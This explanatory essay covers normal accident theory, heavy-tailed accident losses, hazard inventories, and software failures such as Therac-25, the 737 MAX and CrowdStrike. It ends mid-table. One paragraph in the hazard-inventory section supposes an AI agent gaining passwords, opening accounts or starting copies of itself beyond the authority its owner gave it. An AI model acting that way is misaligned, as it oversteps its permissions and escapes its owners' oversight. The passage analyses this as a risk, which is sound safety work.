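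The operators had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because that could damage the pipes. Emergency pumps were adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute, and within five minutes the operators cut the flow to less than 100. About 100 alarms had gone off by then. The pipe below the relief valve was unusually hot, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the operators were used to the heat. It took them 2 hours and 22 minutes to close a back-up valve and stop the leak.

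More than half of the core melted. The containment building held, and the two million people living nearby received, on average, about a sixth of the radiation dose from a chest X-ray. The NRC reports no detectable effects on anyone's health.

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island put most of the blame on the operators. Perrow (1981) replied in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that they had followed their training, and that cutting the flow of water looked like an error only after people understood the accident. New instructions required operators at similar plants to keep the emergency water running. A few months later, doing so proved dangerous at another plant, and the instructions were changed back to nearly what they had been.

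### The chart of interaction and coupling

Perrow calls a system interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. In one of his examples, a tanker scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. Oil seeped through the gash into the pump room, then past a shaft seal into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. No designer had intended this connection between the hull and the engine room. In a system with linear interactions, such as an assembly line, a failure affects the next step and everyone can see why.

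Tight coupling means that there is little slack. The process can't wait, its steps have a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the goal. Any back-up must be part of the design, because there is no time to improvise one. Perrow combined the two properties in a chart, and his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) includes a version of it. Some of his placements were:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
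|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail and marine transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, post offices | Universities, research firms, welfare agencies |

Perrow expected normal accidents in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Universities are complex but not tightly coupled, because if a lecturer falls ill, somebody else can take the class next week. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can usually understand why it failed.

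Perrow also thought that nobody could manage such systems well, because the two properties require opposite kinds of organisation. Tight coupling requires central control, since there is no time for debate and only people at the top can see the whole system. But when a system is also complex, the staff closest to a strange combination of failures have the best chance of working out what is happening, so they need discretion to act. At Three Mile Island, a general rule about the pressurizer led the operators to do the wrong thing, but letting every operator ignore such rules would cause other accidents. Perrow saw no clear solution except redesigning the technology, which would make it somewhat less efficient.

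### Inevitable accidents need not be large

Perrow's claim that normal accidents are inevitable does not imply that accidents get larger as systems become more complex and tightly coupled, and the record gives little support for that idea. Three Mile Island, his main example, killed nobody. He classed dams as linear, yet the Banqiao failure caused at least 26,000 deaths, far more than the immediate death toll of any nuclear, chemical or aircraft accident. Aircraft are in the most dangerous cell of his chart, for complex and tightly coupled systems, but the number of seats limits how many people a crash can kill.

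Coupling probably has some effect on the size of an accident, because a failure that spreads quickly leaves less time to contain it. But when Perrow listed what turns an accident into a catastrophe, he named other things: a large quantity of toxic or explosive material, the wrong wind or a spark, nearby residents who have no warning, and a poor emergency response. Hundreds of chemical plants had the potential for a disaster like Bhopal, but only one such disaster happened. The US government later counted 17 releases with the same potential over 20 years in the United States alone, but each lacked some of the other conditions.

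Perrow did not regard the worst industrial accidents as normal accidents. He attributed Bhopal and Chernobyl to large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he added Fukushima, whose owner had ignored warnings about tsunamis, and wrote that complexity and coupling had "aided" these disasters but had not caused them. Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84 percent of the total cost of nuclear accidents in the published dataset of Wheatley and colleagues. By Perrow's classification, normal accidents therefore caused at most 16 percent of the total, so his theory may be correct and still explain very little about the most severe accidents.

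### Was Three Mile Island preventable?

Hopkins objected in the 1999 article *The limits of normal accident theory* that Perrow's concepts are too vague to determine which accidents the theory covers, and that it covers very few. The vagueness is evident in Perrow's own writing. Perrow's chart classes marine transport as a linear system, but the encyclopedia article containing the chart begins by listing it as complex and tightly coupled. In 1981 Perrow was still using "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as synonyms.

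Two years later, Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, argued that even Perrow's main example was a management failure. Good evidence supports this. The same type of relief valve had failed at least 11 times at other plants. At one of them, Davis-Besse, the operators had also cut the emergency water too early. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to warn its customers. The memo passed between offices for more than a year, and the company sent it out only after Three Mile Island.

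Perrow knew about the memo. He replied that American plants sent the regulator some 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and that nobody could have known which ones would matter. That is a fair defence of the people involved, but it doesn't show that the accident was unpreventable, since sending out one memo might have been enough. It was also possible for an operator to understand what was happening. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, recounts that events at Davis-Besse matched those at Three Mile Island for 20 minutes, until an operator worked out what was wrong. However, Davis-Besse was running at about 9 percent of its capacity, so its core had much less heat to remove. This gave the operator more time to think, which is what Perrow meant by looser coupling.

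No safety record can refute a claim that an accident will happen eventually. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* discusses this problem. Suppose that 400 reactors each have a 3 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. We should then expect a damaged core about every 8 years. If the chance is one in a million, we should expect one every 2,500 years. Core damage is inevitable in the long run at either rate, but only the first would give a government much reason to close its reactors. Perrow did predict in 1981 that American plants would have about 16 more serious accidents or near accidents within five years. He did not define "serious" precisely enough for anyone to check, though no American commercial reactor has since had an accident as bad as Three Mile Island.

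### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, began to study organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. These organisations prioritised safety, trained constantly, studied their own near misses and had back-ups for people as well as machines. They seemed to avoid Perrow's dilemma, because they followed a strict hierarchy in routine work but let the person with the most relevant knowledge decide in an emergency.

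*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that most of these cases support Perrow. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors with few connections and spaced aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather. The Berkeley researchers themselves wrote that staff in these organisations knew nearly everything technical about their work, which is hardly true of a complex system in Perrow's sense. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, had just over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and NASA had granted more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems with them.

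Diablo Canyon is a better counterexample, since a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, but its good record is weak evidence. Its two reactors have run for about 40 years. At the historical rate of 3 damaged cores per 10,000 reactor-years, two average reactors would have a 98 percent chance of running that long without core damage.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. He had expected the high-reliability theory to fit better, because there had been no accidental nuclear war, but the details matched Perrow's theory more closely. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound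 as the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway.

In this case a safety device had created the danger. Sagan also found that military units hid mistakes to protect their own interests, so the organisation often failed to learn from them. This strengthens Perrow's conclusion but changes the explanation, as Hopkins pointed out, because secrecy and self-interest are not properties of the technology.

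Dulac and colleagues accept much of Perrow's diagnosis but reject his pessimism. They agree that back-ups add complexity and can cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, causing part of the core to melt. But engineers can also make a plant safer by simplifying it, using less dangerous materials or separating its parts. They do not need to foresee every accident. A shipbuilder, for example, can provide lifeboats without knowing why the ship might sink. Perrow would have agreed with much of this, since he recommended looser designs himself. The remaining disagreement is about whether companies will accept the loss of efficiency, which depends more on economics and regulation than on the theory.

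### Tests on refineries

*Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (Wolf, 2001) points out that the theory has had very few statistical tests. Frederick Wolf tried to add one using data on American oil refineries. Perrow wrote that an early version of this work supported and extended his theory.

Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 refineries from 1993 to 1997. He compared each refinery's resources with its number of accidental releases of hazardous substances that were large enough to require a report. The two were related, and a relationship that strong would appear by chance in only about one in 100 such studies. Wolf suggested that managers with tight budgets cut spare staff, time and equipment, which makes a plant more tightly coupled than its technology requires. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental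 Reliability & Safety* describes the same result after allowing for differences in complexity and coupling.

The title *Normal accident theory validated* is too strong. Managers set budgets, so the finding fits Hopkins's argument as well as Perrow's. Statistical significance also doesn't measure how much resources matter. Most reportable releases are small, so the study concerns how often accidents happen rather than how severe they are.

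Later work has concentrated on measurement. John Sammarco proposed measures of interactive complexity for safety-related computer systems in 2005, and Wolf and a co-author reported in 2007 that complexity and coupling interacted as Perrow had predicted. Better measures would answer the charge of vagueness, but researchers would need many large accidents to test whether severity rises with complexity, and 70 refineries have very few in five years.

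### How a cascade can produce a heavy tail

Mathematical models make a clearer case than the accident record that coupling affects severity. The simplest is the branching process. One part fails, and each failure then causes a random number of further failures, with an average of λ. The expected total is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ), if λ is less than 1

A higher λ represents tighter coupling. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that a cascade contains exactly n failures is

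P(n) = e^(−λn) (λn)^(n−1) / n!

The table gives the results for three values of λ.

| Average further failures (λ) | Expected total | Chance of 10 or more | Chance of 100 or more | Chance of 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 73 | 1 in 57 billion | Practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 57 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1.0 | Infinite | 1 in 4 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 40 |

If each failure triggers an average of 0.5 further failures, about 61 percent of cascades end with the first failure and about 95 percent end within five. If the average is exactly 1, every cascade still ends eventually, but the sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.5. Raising the average from 0.9 to 1 hardly changes the chance of a cascade of ten failures, but it makes a cascade of at least 1,000 about 2,500 times more likely. An engineer who had seen only small cascades would therefore struggle to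 tell whether a system's average was 0.9 or 1.

The model also supports the advice to loosen coupling. Preventing half of the initial failures halves the number of large cascades, while lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.5 practically eliminates them.

An exponent of 0.5 is close to the 0.55 that Wheatley and colleagues fitted to the cost of nuclear accidents, but this is weak evidence that reactors behave like a branching process with λ near 1. The model describes the number of failures, not their cost, and the range of aircraft sizes alone can produce a similarly heavy tail.

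It is also unclear why a real system would have a λ so close to 1. One possible explanation comes from models of electricity blackouts. Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and their colleagues simulated a power grid in which demand grows slowly, so that each line carries more load and its failure is more likely to overload others. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the lines that failed. Growth in demand raises λ and repairs lower it, and the grid settles near the point where blackout sizes follow a power law. The sizes of real blackouts in North America from 1984 to 1998 also roughly followed a power law. This explanation depends on operators using up spare capacity until something breaks, which is plausible for a grid under commercial pressure but less so for a reactor whose regulator fixes its safety margins.

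Jean Carlson and John Doyle proposed another mechanism in 1999, which they called highly optimized tolerance. Their example is a forest where sparks fall more often in some places than in others. The owner can cut firebreaks, but each one loses some timber. The most profitable plan has many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. Most fires then stay small, but an occasional spark in an area with few firebreaks burns a huge block of trees.

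A short calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose each type of accident has probability p and does damage 1/r, where r is the money spent on limiting that damage, and the total budget is fixed. The expected loss is the sum of p/r over all types, which is smallest when r is proportional to the square root of p. An accident that is 100 times less likely should therefore get a tenth of the money, and it will do ten times as much damage.

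In this model the largest accidents are a result of sensible planning. But the plan relies on estimated probabilities, so if a supposedly rare accident is really 100 times more likely, it will cause 100 times the losses the planner expected over the years. Fukushima fits the pattern loosely. The plant could cope with ordinary faults but not with a tsunami of that height, but its owner ignored warnings, whereas the model assumes a planner who is trying to optimise.

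### Do safety measures make large accidents worse?

Nuclear losses after 1979 had a lower median but a heavier tail, which Sornette and his co-authors took as a sign that reforms had suppressed moderate accidents but not extreme ones. The change in losses can't establish the stronger claim that safety measures prevent small accidents but cause larger ones.

Suppose an industry has 100 accidents a year, ten of them large, and a reform prevents 60 of the small ones. The share of large accidents rises from 10 to 25 percent, so the severity distribution looks worse even though the number of large accidents hasn't changed. To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to find that large accidents had become more frequent per reactor-year.

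There is no good evidence that they have. Chernobyl and Fukushima both happened after 1979, but only about 2,000 of the industry's first 15,000 reactor-years came before 1980. At a constant rate of two such accidents per 15,000 reactor-years, the chance of having none before 1980 would still have been 77 percent. The precursor studies, though they depend on risk models, found a steep fall in core damage at American reactors after Three Mile Island. In aviation, very large crashes seem to have become rarer at roughly the same rate as smaller ones.

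The best support for the stronger claim comes from simulations. When Carreras and colleagues tested ways of preventing blackouts in their model in 2003, some measures that reduced small blackouts made large ones more frequent. Fewer small failures led to fewer repairs, and the grid ran closer to its limits. This could happen in a real industry if managers responded to every safety improvement by running the plant harder. Sagan warned of the same effect with back-up systems.

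Whether preventing small accidents also helps prevent large ones probably depends on how it is done. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) counted at least 80 fires at American refineries in just over two years, and quoted industry guidance that a fire causing only $2,500 of damage may reveal a weakness that could later cause a much worse accident. A refinery that repairs the weakness should have fewer accidents of every size, but the weakness remains if the refinery only gets better at putting out small fires.

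## What limits the size of an industrial accident, and does software have such a limit?

A chemical works that stores 50 tonnes of chlorine cannot release more than 50 tonnes, however badly its equipment and staff fail. A site's hazard inventory is the quantity of dangerous material or energy that an accident there could release, and it limits the size of a chemical or nuclear accident. Most accidents stay far below this limit because the material has to escape, spread and reach people before it can kill anyone.

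### From the reactor core to the death toll

Burgherr and colleagues estimated these steps for the EPR, the newer reactor in their comparison of energy sources. They sorted hypothetical accidents into release classes by how well the containment building works, and calculated how much of the core's radioactive material would escape in each. The table gives three of the classes for an American site with a medium population density. The ranges come from using two models, one detailed and one simplified.

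| Containment building | Share of the core's caesium released | Late cancer deaths | Severely contaminated land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | 4 billionths | Practically none | Practically none |
| Fails early | 0.3% | 135–357 | 120–200 km² |
| Bypassed | 60% | 16,200–19,400 | 18,100–22,000 km² |

The hazard inventory is the same in every row. Even in the mildest class, 72 percent of the caesium escapes from the fuel and 54 percent reaches the containment building. Only about one part in 90 million then leaks out of that building, and an outer building and its ventilation system stop more than half of that leak. In the worst class, the material escapes through pipes that bypass the containment, so these barriers don't stop it.

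The limit depends on both the reactor's core and the number of people living nearby. About 2.2 million people live within 80 kilometres of the American site, compared with 830,000 around a Finnish site and 7.75 million around one in China. Burgherr and colleagues assume that deaths rise in proportion to population, but admit that they have not tested this. On that assumption, the worst release would kill about 6,000 to 7,000 people in Finland and 56,000 to 67,000 in China.

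Costs vary much less than deaths. In the simplified model, the mildest accident kills practically nobody but still costs $15 billion because the owner loses the plant. The worst costs $195 billion, only 13 times as much.

### How many people does a tonne of chlorine kill?

Counting the lethal doses in a quantity of a chemical greatly exaggerates its danger. In *Quantification as a Means of Control of Toxic Hazards*, Marshall (1982) calculated that a tonne of chlorine could in theory kill 3.5 million people. When the German army released 166 tonnes at Ypres in April 1915, in conditions that favoured high casualties, the gas killed about 5,000 soldiers, or 30 per tonne. Industrial chlorine accidents have killed about 0.33 people per tonne, about a ten-millionth of the theoretical figure, and nearly all of the dead were employees.

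Marshall called the number of deaths per tonne the mortality index. For ammonia it is about 0.02, which is a fifteenth of the figure for chlorine, although ammonia is some 200 times less toxic. Toxicity alone is a poor guide to the number of deaths because a poison also needs energy to spread it to people. Gases stored as liquids under pressure have the most energy, since they boil into a cloud as soon as the tank breaks, and solids have almost none. In 1976 a column burst at Manfredonia in Italy and scattered about 10 tonnes of arsenic compounds over 10 square kilometres, but nobody died.

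Predicting the deaths from a particular release is much harder than calculating an average. An analyst has to estimate the size and speed of the leak, the speed and direction of the wind, the stability of the air, how many people are nearby, and whether they can get indoors. Marshall warned that the result cannot be more accurate than the least accurate of these estimates.

*Using historic accident data to estimate the potential fatalities* (Najjar, 2007) found only a weak link between the mass of chemicals in an accident and the number of deaths. Across 101 fires and explosions, involving from 2 kilograms to 95,000 tonnes of chemicals, the rank correlation was 0.3, where 1 would mean that deaths always rose with mass. For transport accidents it was practically zero. The data are rough, because the recorded mass was sometimes just the capacity of the container.

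The mortality index is an average, so the worst accidents can kill far more people than it predicts. Najjar quotes a later figure from Marshall of 12.5 deaths per tonne of methyl isocyanate, which would imply 500 deaths at Bhopal, about an eighth of the official count. An earlier study of 352 explosions also found that Marshall's formulas predicted deaths poorly, and proposed using the mass of material to estimate the maximum number of deaths instead. That seems better, since a large stock makes a very deadly accident possible but not typical.

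### Storing less

The Seveso directives use inventories to decide which sites need extra safety measures, but they don't limit the size of an accident, because a site may exceed the thresholds if it takes those measures. The draft that Marshall examined in 1981 set thresholds of 50 tonnes for chlorine and 500 tonnes for ammonia, though later versions changed the quantities. By Marshall's index, losing 50 tonnes of chlorine would kill about 15 people, one or two of them outside the plant, and losing 500 tonnes of ammonia would kill about 10. Marshall thought these two thresholds made rough sense. The threshold for mustard gas was 1 kilogram, implying it was 50,000 times as dangerous as chlorine, even though it had proved less lethal in the First World War.

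The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz wanted companies to reduce their inventories of hazardous material. He set out the idea in a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", according to the chemical engineering magazine CEP (2012). Engineers now call it inherently safer design. A company can use less of a dangerous material, replace it with a safer one, keep it in a less dangerous form or eliminate the hazardous step.

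In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz suggests replacing some large reaction vessels with long, thin tubes. In theory, a tube 5 centimetres wide can carry 20,000 tonnes a year, or about 38 kilograms a minute. If the tube broke and material kept flowing at that rate, closing a valve after five minutes would limit the leak to about 200 kilograms. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, the worst leak at Bhopal would have been a few kilograms if the plant had used its methyl isocyanate as it was made.

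Kletz reports that many companies drastically cut their stocks of hazardous chemicals after Bhopal but were slow to adopt safer equipment. One compact distillation machine could cost half as much as the equipment it replaced. Few companies bought it, because managers doubted its reliability and the saving was small compared with the cost of a whole project.

A nuclear reactor cannot run without a radioactive core, so its designers have to limit how much radioactive material can escape. Burgherr and colleagues also studied a gas-cooled reactor with a quarter of the EPR's heat output. Its worst release of caesium would be about 270 times smaller than the EPR's, assuming the amount of caesium in conventional cores rises in proportion to power. However, they say that safety studies of such reactors are in their infancy and that older gas-cooled reactors have a very poor operating history. A reactor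 whose worst possible accident is smaller could still have accidents more often.

### What a ceiling does to a heavy tail

Even a tail exponent below 1 gives a finite mean once there is a largest possible accident. Wheatley and colleagues give the formula for a Pareto distribution cut off at a ceiling:

mean = [α / (1 − α)] × (c^(1−α) − u^(1−α)) / (u^(−α) − c^(−α))

Here u is the threshold, c is the ceiling and α is the tail exponent. The table uses their threshold of $20 million, an exponent of 0.55 and ceilings based on the $166 billion cost of Fukushima. The last column gives the probability that none of 59 accidents, the number they had for the years after 1980, would exceed each ceiling if costs actually had no upper limit.

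| Largest possible accident | Mean loss | Chance that 59 accidents without a ceiling would all stay within this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Fukushima | $1.4 billion | 66% |
| 10 Fukushimas | $4.0 billion | 89% |
| 100 Fukushimas | $11 billion | 97% |

Raising the ceiling a hundredfold makes the mean eight times as high but leaves the median at about $70 million. The accident record is little help in choosing between the rows, because each ceiling would probably produce a similar record. Wheatley and colleagues saw no sign of a ceiling in the data, such as several losses bunched just below some maximum.

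Their preprint gives somewhat different means for this distribution: $1.5 billion, $5.4 billion and $20 billion. But two rows of its table appear to be swapped, because the formula for this simple distribution gives the figures printed for a second version with a heavier tail above $1.1 billion, and the formula for that version gives the figures printed for the simple one.

In an engineering estimate by Burgherr and colleagues, the worst EPR accident would cost $195 billion, only slightly more than Fukushima. If costs rose in proportion to population, the same accident at the Chinese site would cost about four times as much as Fukushima. A ceiling of one to ten times the cost of Fukushima therefore seems reasonable for many single reactors. An accident at a site with several reactors or near a large city could exceed it. Wheatley and colleagues mention losses of up to tens of trillions of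 dollars if an accident made New York or Zurich uninhabitable. Tens of trillions would be at least 60 times the cost of Fukushima.

The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb have studied the same problem for pandemics. Chen and Wang cite their finding that the exponent for pandemic deaths is below 1, which would imply an infinite mean, although no pandemic can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by stretching the scale near the ceiling:

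z = L − H × ln[(H − y) / (H − L)]

Here y is the death toll, z is the transformed toll, L is the smallest toll in the data and H is the world's population. With a population of 8 billion, the transformation barely changes a toll of 10 million but raises a toll of 4 billion to about 5.5 billion. z approaches infinity as y approaches H. Fitting a heavy tail to z and converting the result back into deaths gives a finite mean.

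The method explains that a bounded quantity can look unbounded in the data because nearly all the observations lie far below the limit. But it requires a value for that limit, H, which is easy to find for a pandemic and hard to find for a nuclear accident measured in dollars. Chen and Wang warn that imposing a bound can produce varying or even misleading results, as the difference between $1.4 billion and $11 billion illustrates.

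### What limits the harm from software?

A program contains nothing toxic or explosive, yet cyber losses have a tail about as heavy as that of nuclear losses. Chen and Wang also cite exponents of 1 or less for some cost overruns in information technology projects. The nearest equivalent of a hazard inventory is the number of copies of a program multiplied by the harm each copy could do with the access it has been given, such as control of a valve, a bank account or a customer database. How much of this potential harm occurs depends on how quickly a fault spreads and how soon someone stops it.

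One view is that software has no built-in limit on the size of an accident. A chlorine tank is empty after one accident, but a faulty program can repeat its mistake indefinitely, and copying it costs almost nothing. The opposing view is that whatever the software controls sets the limit. A program cannot release more chlorine than the tank holds or transfer more money than the bank can pay.

A program's authority determines how much loss it can cause, and its size or sophistication may have no effect. A text editor on an isolated computer can destroy the documents stored there, while a program of the same length on a single computer at a bank might be able to transfer billions of dollars.

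The second view also holds for a program that runs one plant. If the plant stores 50 tonnes of chlorine, the worst software failure can release no more than the worst mechanical failure. But software can make the worst case more likely. Suppose that a large release requires three safety systems to fail, and that each fails independently one time in 100. All three fail together one time in a million. If a single program controls all three, and it fails in a way that disables them all one time in 1,000, the large release becomes 1,000 times more likely. A mechanical relief valve that the program cannot override would restore some of the lost protection.

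The first view becomes more persuasive when many plants are involved. Marshall estimated that there were about 1,000 major chlorine installations in the world. If each held 50 tonnes and all of them released it, the mortality index would give about 15,000 deaths, compared with 15 for a single plant. Each plant still has its own limit, but a shared fault can affect all of them at once. An earthquake or flood can also damage several plants together, but only within one region.

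Suppose that each of the 1,000 plants has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its whole stock in a given year. That rate is far too high for real plants, but it makes the arithmetic easy:

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 15 | 15 |
| Typical pattern | About one release a year | All 1,000 plants once in 1,000 years |
| Chance of 10 or more releases in a year | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |

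The two columns have the same expected deaths but completely different severity distributions, so a regulator who looked only at the average would miss the difference. The regulator also couldn't use accident records from plants with independent faults to predict the release that a shared program could cause, and even a century of operation with the shared program would probably include no accidents.

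Giving each program as little authority as possible is a fairly direct software equivalent of Kletz's approach. A bank can limit the amount that a program may transfer in a day. Plants can use programs from different suppliers, so that one fault affects fewer of them. Companies can also slow the spread of a fault. If a supplier sends an update to 10 plants first and any fault appears within a day, the maximum death toll falls from 15,000 to 150. This works less well for a fault that stays hidden for months, because the update will have reached every plant before the fault appears.

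An AI agent may be able to increase the size of the accident it could cause. A chlorine tank cannot add to its own contents, but an agent that can obtain passwords, open accounts or start more copies of itself can gain authority that its owner never meant to give it. Its initial permissions are then only a lower bound on its hazard inventory. The upper bound is everything it could come to control, which nobody can simply look up.

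The borrowed ceiling still exists in principle, but for financial losses it may be too high to help forecasters much. With the exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 that Chen and Wang cite for cyber losses, raising the ceiling by a factor of 1,000 makes the mean loss about 8 to 16 times as high. Two forecasters who agreed on every recorded loss could therefore differ by that much in their estimates of the mean, if one thought that a fault could ruin at most one company and the other thought that it could spread to a thousand.

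## How much harm have software failures done?

The deadliest accidents in which software played a central part were the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The most expensive accidental computer outage was probably the one caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which cost large American companies an estimated $5.4 billion. The Banqiao dam failure killed at least 75 times as many people as the 737 MAX crashes, and the Fukushima nuclear accident cost about 30 times as much as the CrowdStrike outage. But the CrowdStrike update disabled about 8.5 million computers in little more than an hour, and no industrial accident has affected so many sites at once.

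### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of the patients died of their injuries.

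To make X-rays, the machine fired a very strong electron beam at a metal target. In Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the setting to electrons. The program ran several tasks at once, and they shared memory. If the correction came within about eight seconds, while the magnets were still moving into place, one of the tasks did not register it. The machine then fired the strong beam with no target in its path. This is called a race condition because the result depends on which task finishes first. A different bug caused the last overdose. A counter that could not go above 255 returned to zero on every 256th pass, and at zero the program skipped a safety check.

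AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had related software faults but injured nobody, because separate circuits and mechanical interlocks stopped the beam. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors because it assumed testing had removed most of them. It estimated a 1 in 100 billion chance that the computer would select the wrong energy, but gave no justification for the number.

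Regulators acted slowly, and AECL gave them and its customers poor information. Canada's radiation protection bureau asked for more hardware interlocks in November 1985, after two overdoses, but four more overdoses followed. In February 1986 AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no similar incidents, although it had already investigated one in Ontario and a patient in Georgia was suing it. The US Food and Drug Administration declared the machine defective in May 1986, but told hospitals to stop using it for routine treatment only after the sixth overdose.

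### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the tail to bring the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were at too steep an angle to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor MCAS was using was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and the crash killed all 189 people aboard. Less than five months later, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and that crash killed 157 people.

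MCAS did what Boeing had specified, so more testing of the code against its specification would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. Leveson and Turner wrote in 1993 that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as failing to consider a situation, and that the Therac-25 was unusual because its code contained errors.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. In an early safety assessment, MCAS could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees, but many of the FAA's engineers did not know about the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds, although it had left MCAS out of their manual. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over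 the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the planes keep flying.

A list of accidents can also miss deaths that software causes through human decisions. Horizon, an accounting system at the British Post Office, reported shortfalls that did not exist, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local branches. In 2025 a public inquiry found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

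### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. A technician had installed new software on only seven of its eight order-routing servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, and the eighth server still contained that function. When the market opened, that server sent out orders without keeping track of those it had already filled. Staff then removed the new software from the other seven servers, which caused them to do the same thing. Knight had no automatic limit to stop trading when its losses or holdings grew too large.

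Unlike Knight's error, which ruined one company, an error by the security company CrowdStrike spread to thousands. CrowdStrike's security program runs in the core of Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a small data file that made the program look for a 21st value in a list of 20, which crashed their computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to restart and repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost service. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million.

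The count of 8.5 million devices comes from Microsoft, which said they were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The $5.4 billion figure comes from Parametrix, which monitors cloud services for insurers, and covers direct losses at the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix expected insurance to pay for only 10 to 20 percent of this. CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, estimated insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Both companies modelled the losses rather than adding up claims, so the figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

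### Cloud outages in 2025

Cloud providers rent out computing and network services to other companies, so a fault at one provider can disable thousands of websites and apps. Four large outages in 2025 had accidental causes:

| Date | Provider | Cause | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Google Cloud | A policy with blank fields crashed a program that checks requests | 7 hours |
| 20 October | Amazon Web Services | A race condition deleted the internet address of a database service | 15 hours |
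| 29 October | Microsoft Azure | A faulty configuration change in a service that directs traffic | 8 hours |
| 18 November | Cloudflare | A file doubled in size and exceeded a program's limit | 6 hours |

At Google, the faulty policy reached servers around the world within seconds. The Amazon outage came almost 40 years after the overdoses in Tyler and began with the same type of fault. CyberCube estimated the outage's insured losses at $38 million to $581 million, while Parametrix estimated that American companies had lost $500 million to $650 million. Insurance pays for so little partly because many policies cover an outage only after it has lasted 8 or 12 hours.

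These losses are modest for events that affected so many people. Many customers came back later, so a company's lost sales on the day overstate its permanent loss. A much longer outage could cost more per day, since companies can postpone payments and deliveries for a day but not for a month.

### How likely are 1,000 copies to fail together?

Common-mode failure makes these accidents large. Suppose that 1,000 computers each have a probability of 0.001 of failing on any given day. As with the chlorine plants, the expected number of failures is the same whether the computers fail independently or all share one fault, in this case one a day. But the probability of losing all 1,000 on the same day is 1 in 10^3,000 if they fail independently and 1 in 1,000 if they share one fault, which is once every 2.7 years on average.

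The shared fault also produces a misleadingly good record. Computers that share it run without failure on 99.9 percent of days and have a 69 percent chance of going a year without one. Independent computers have practically no chance of such a year. A manager who compared the two groups after a year would probably conclude that the computers with the shared fault were safer, even though they are more dangerous.

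Most real systems lie between these extremes. Karl Fleming, an American engineer, proposed the beta-factor model for nuclear safety systems in 1975. It divides each unit's failure probability p into two parts. A share β (beta) comes from causes that disable every unit at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect one unit at a time. For a large group,

P(all units fail) ≈ β × p

| Beta | Average failures per day | Chance of losing all 1,000 on a given day | Average interval |
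|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 10^3,000 | Practically never |
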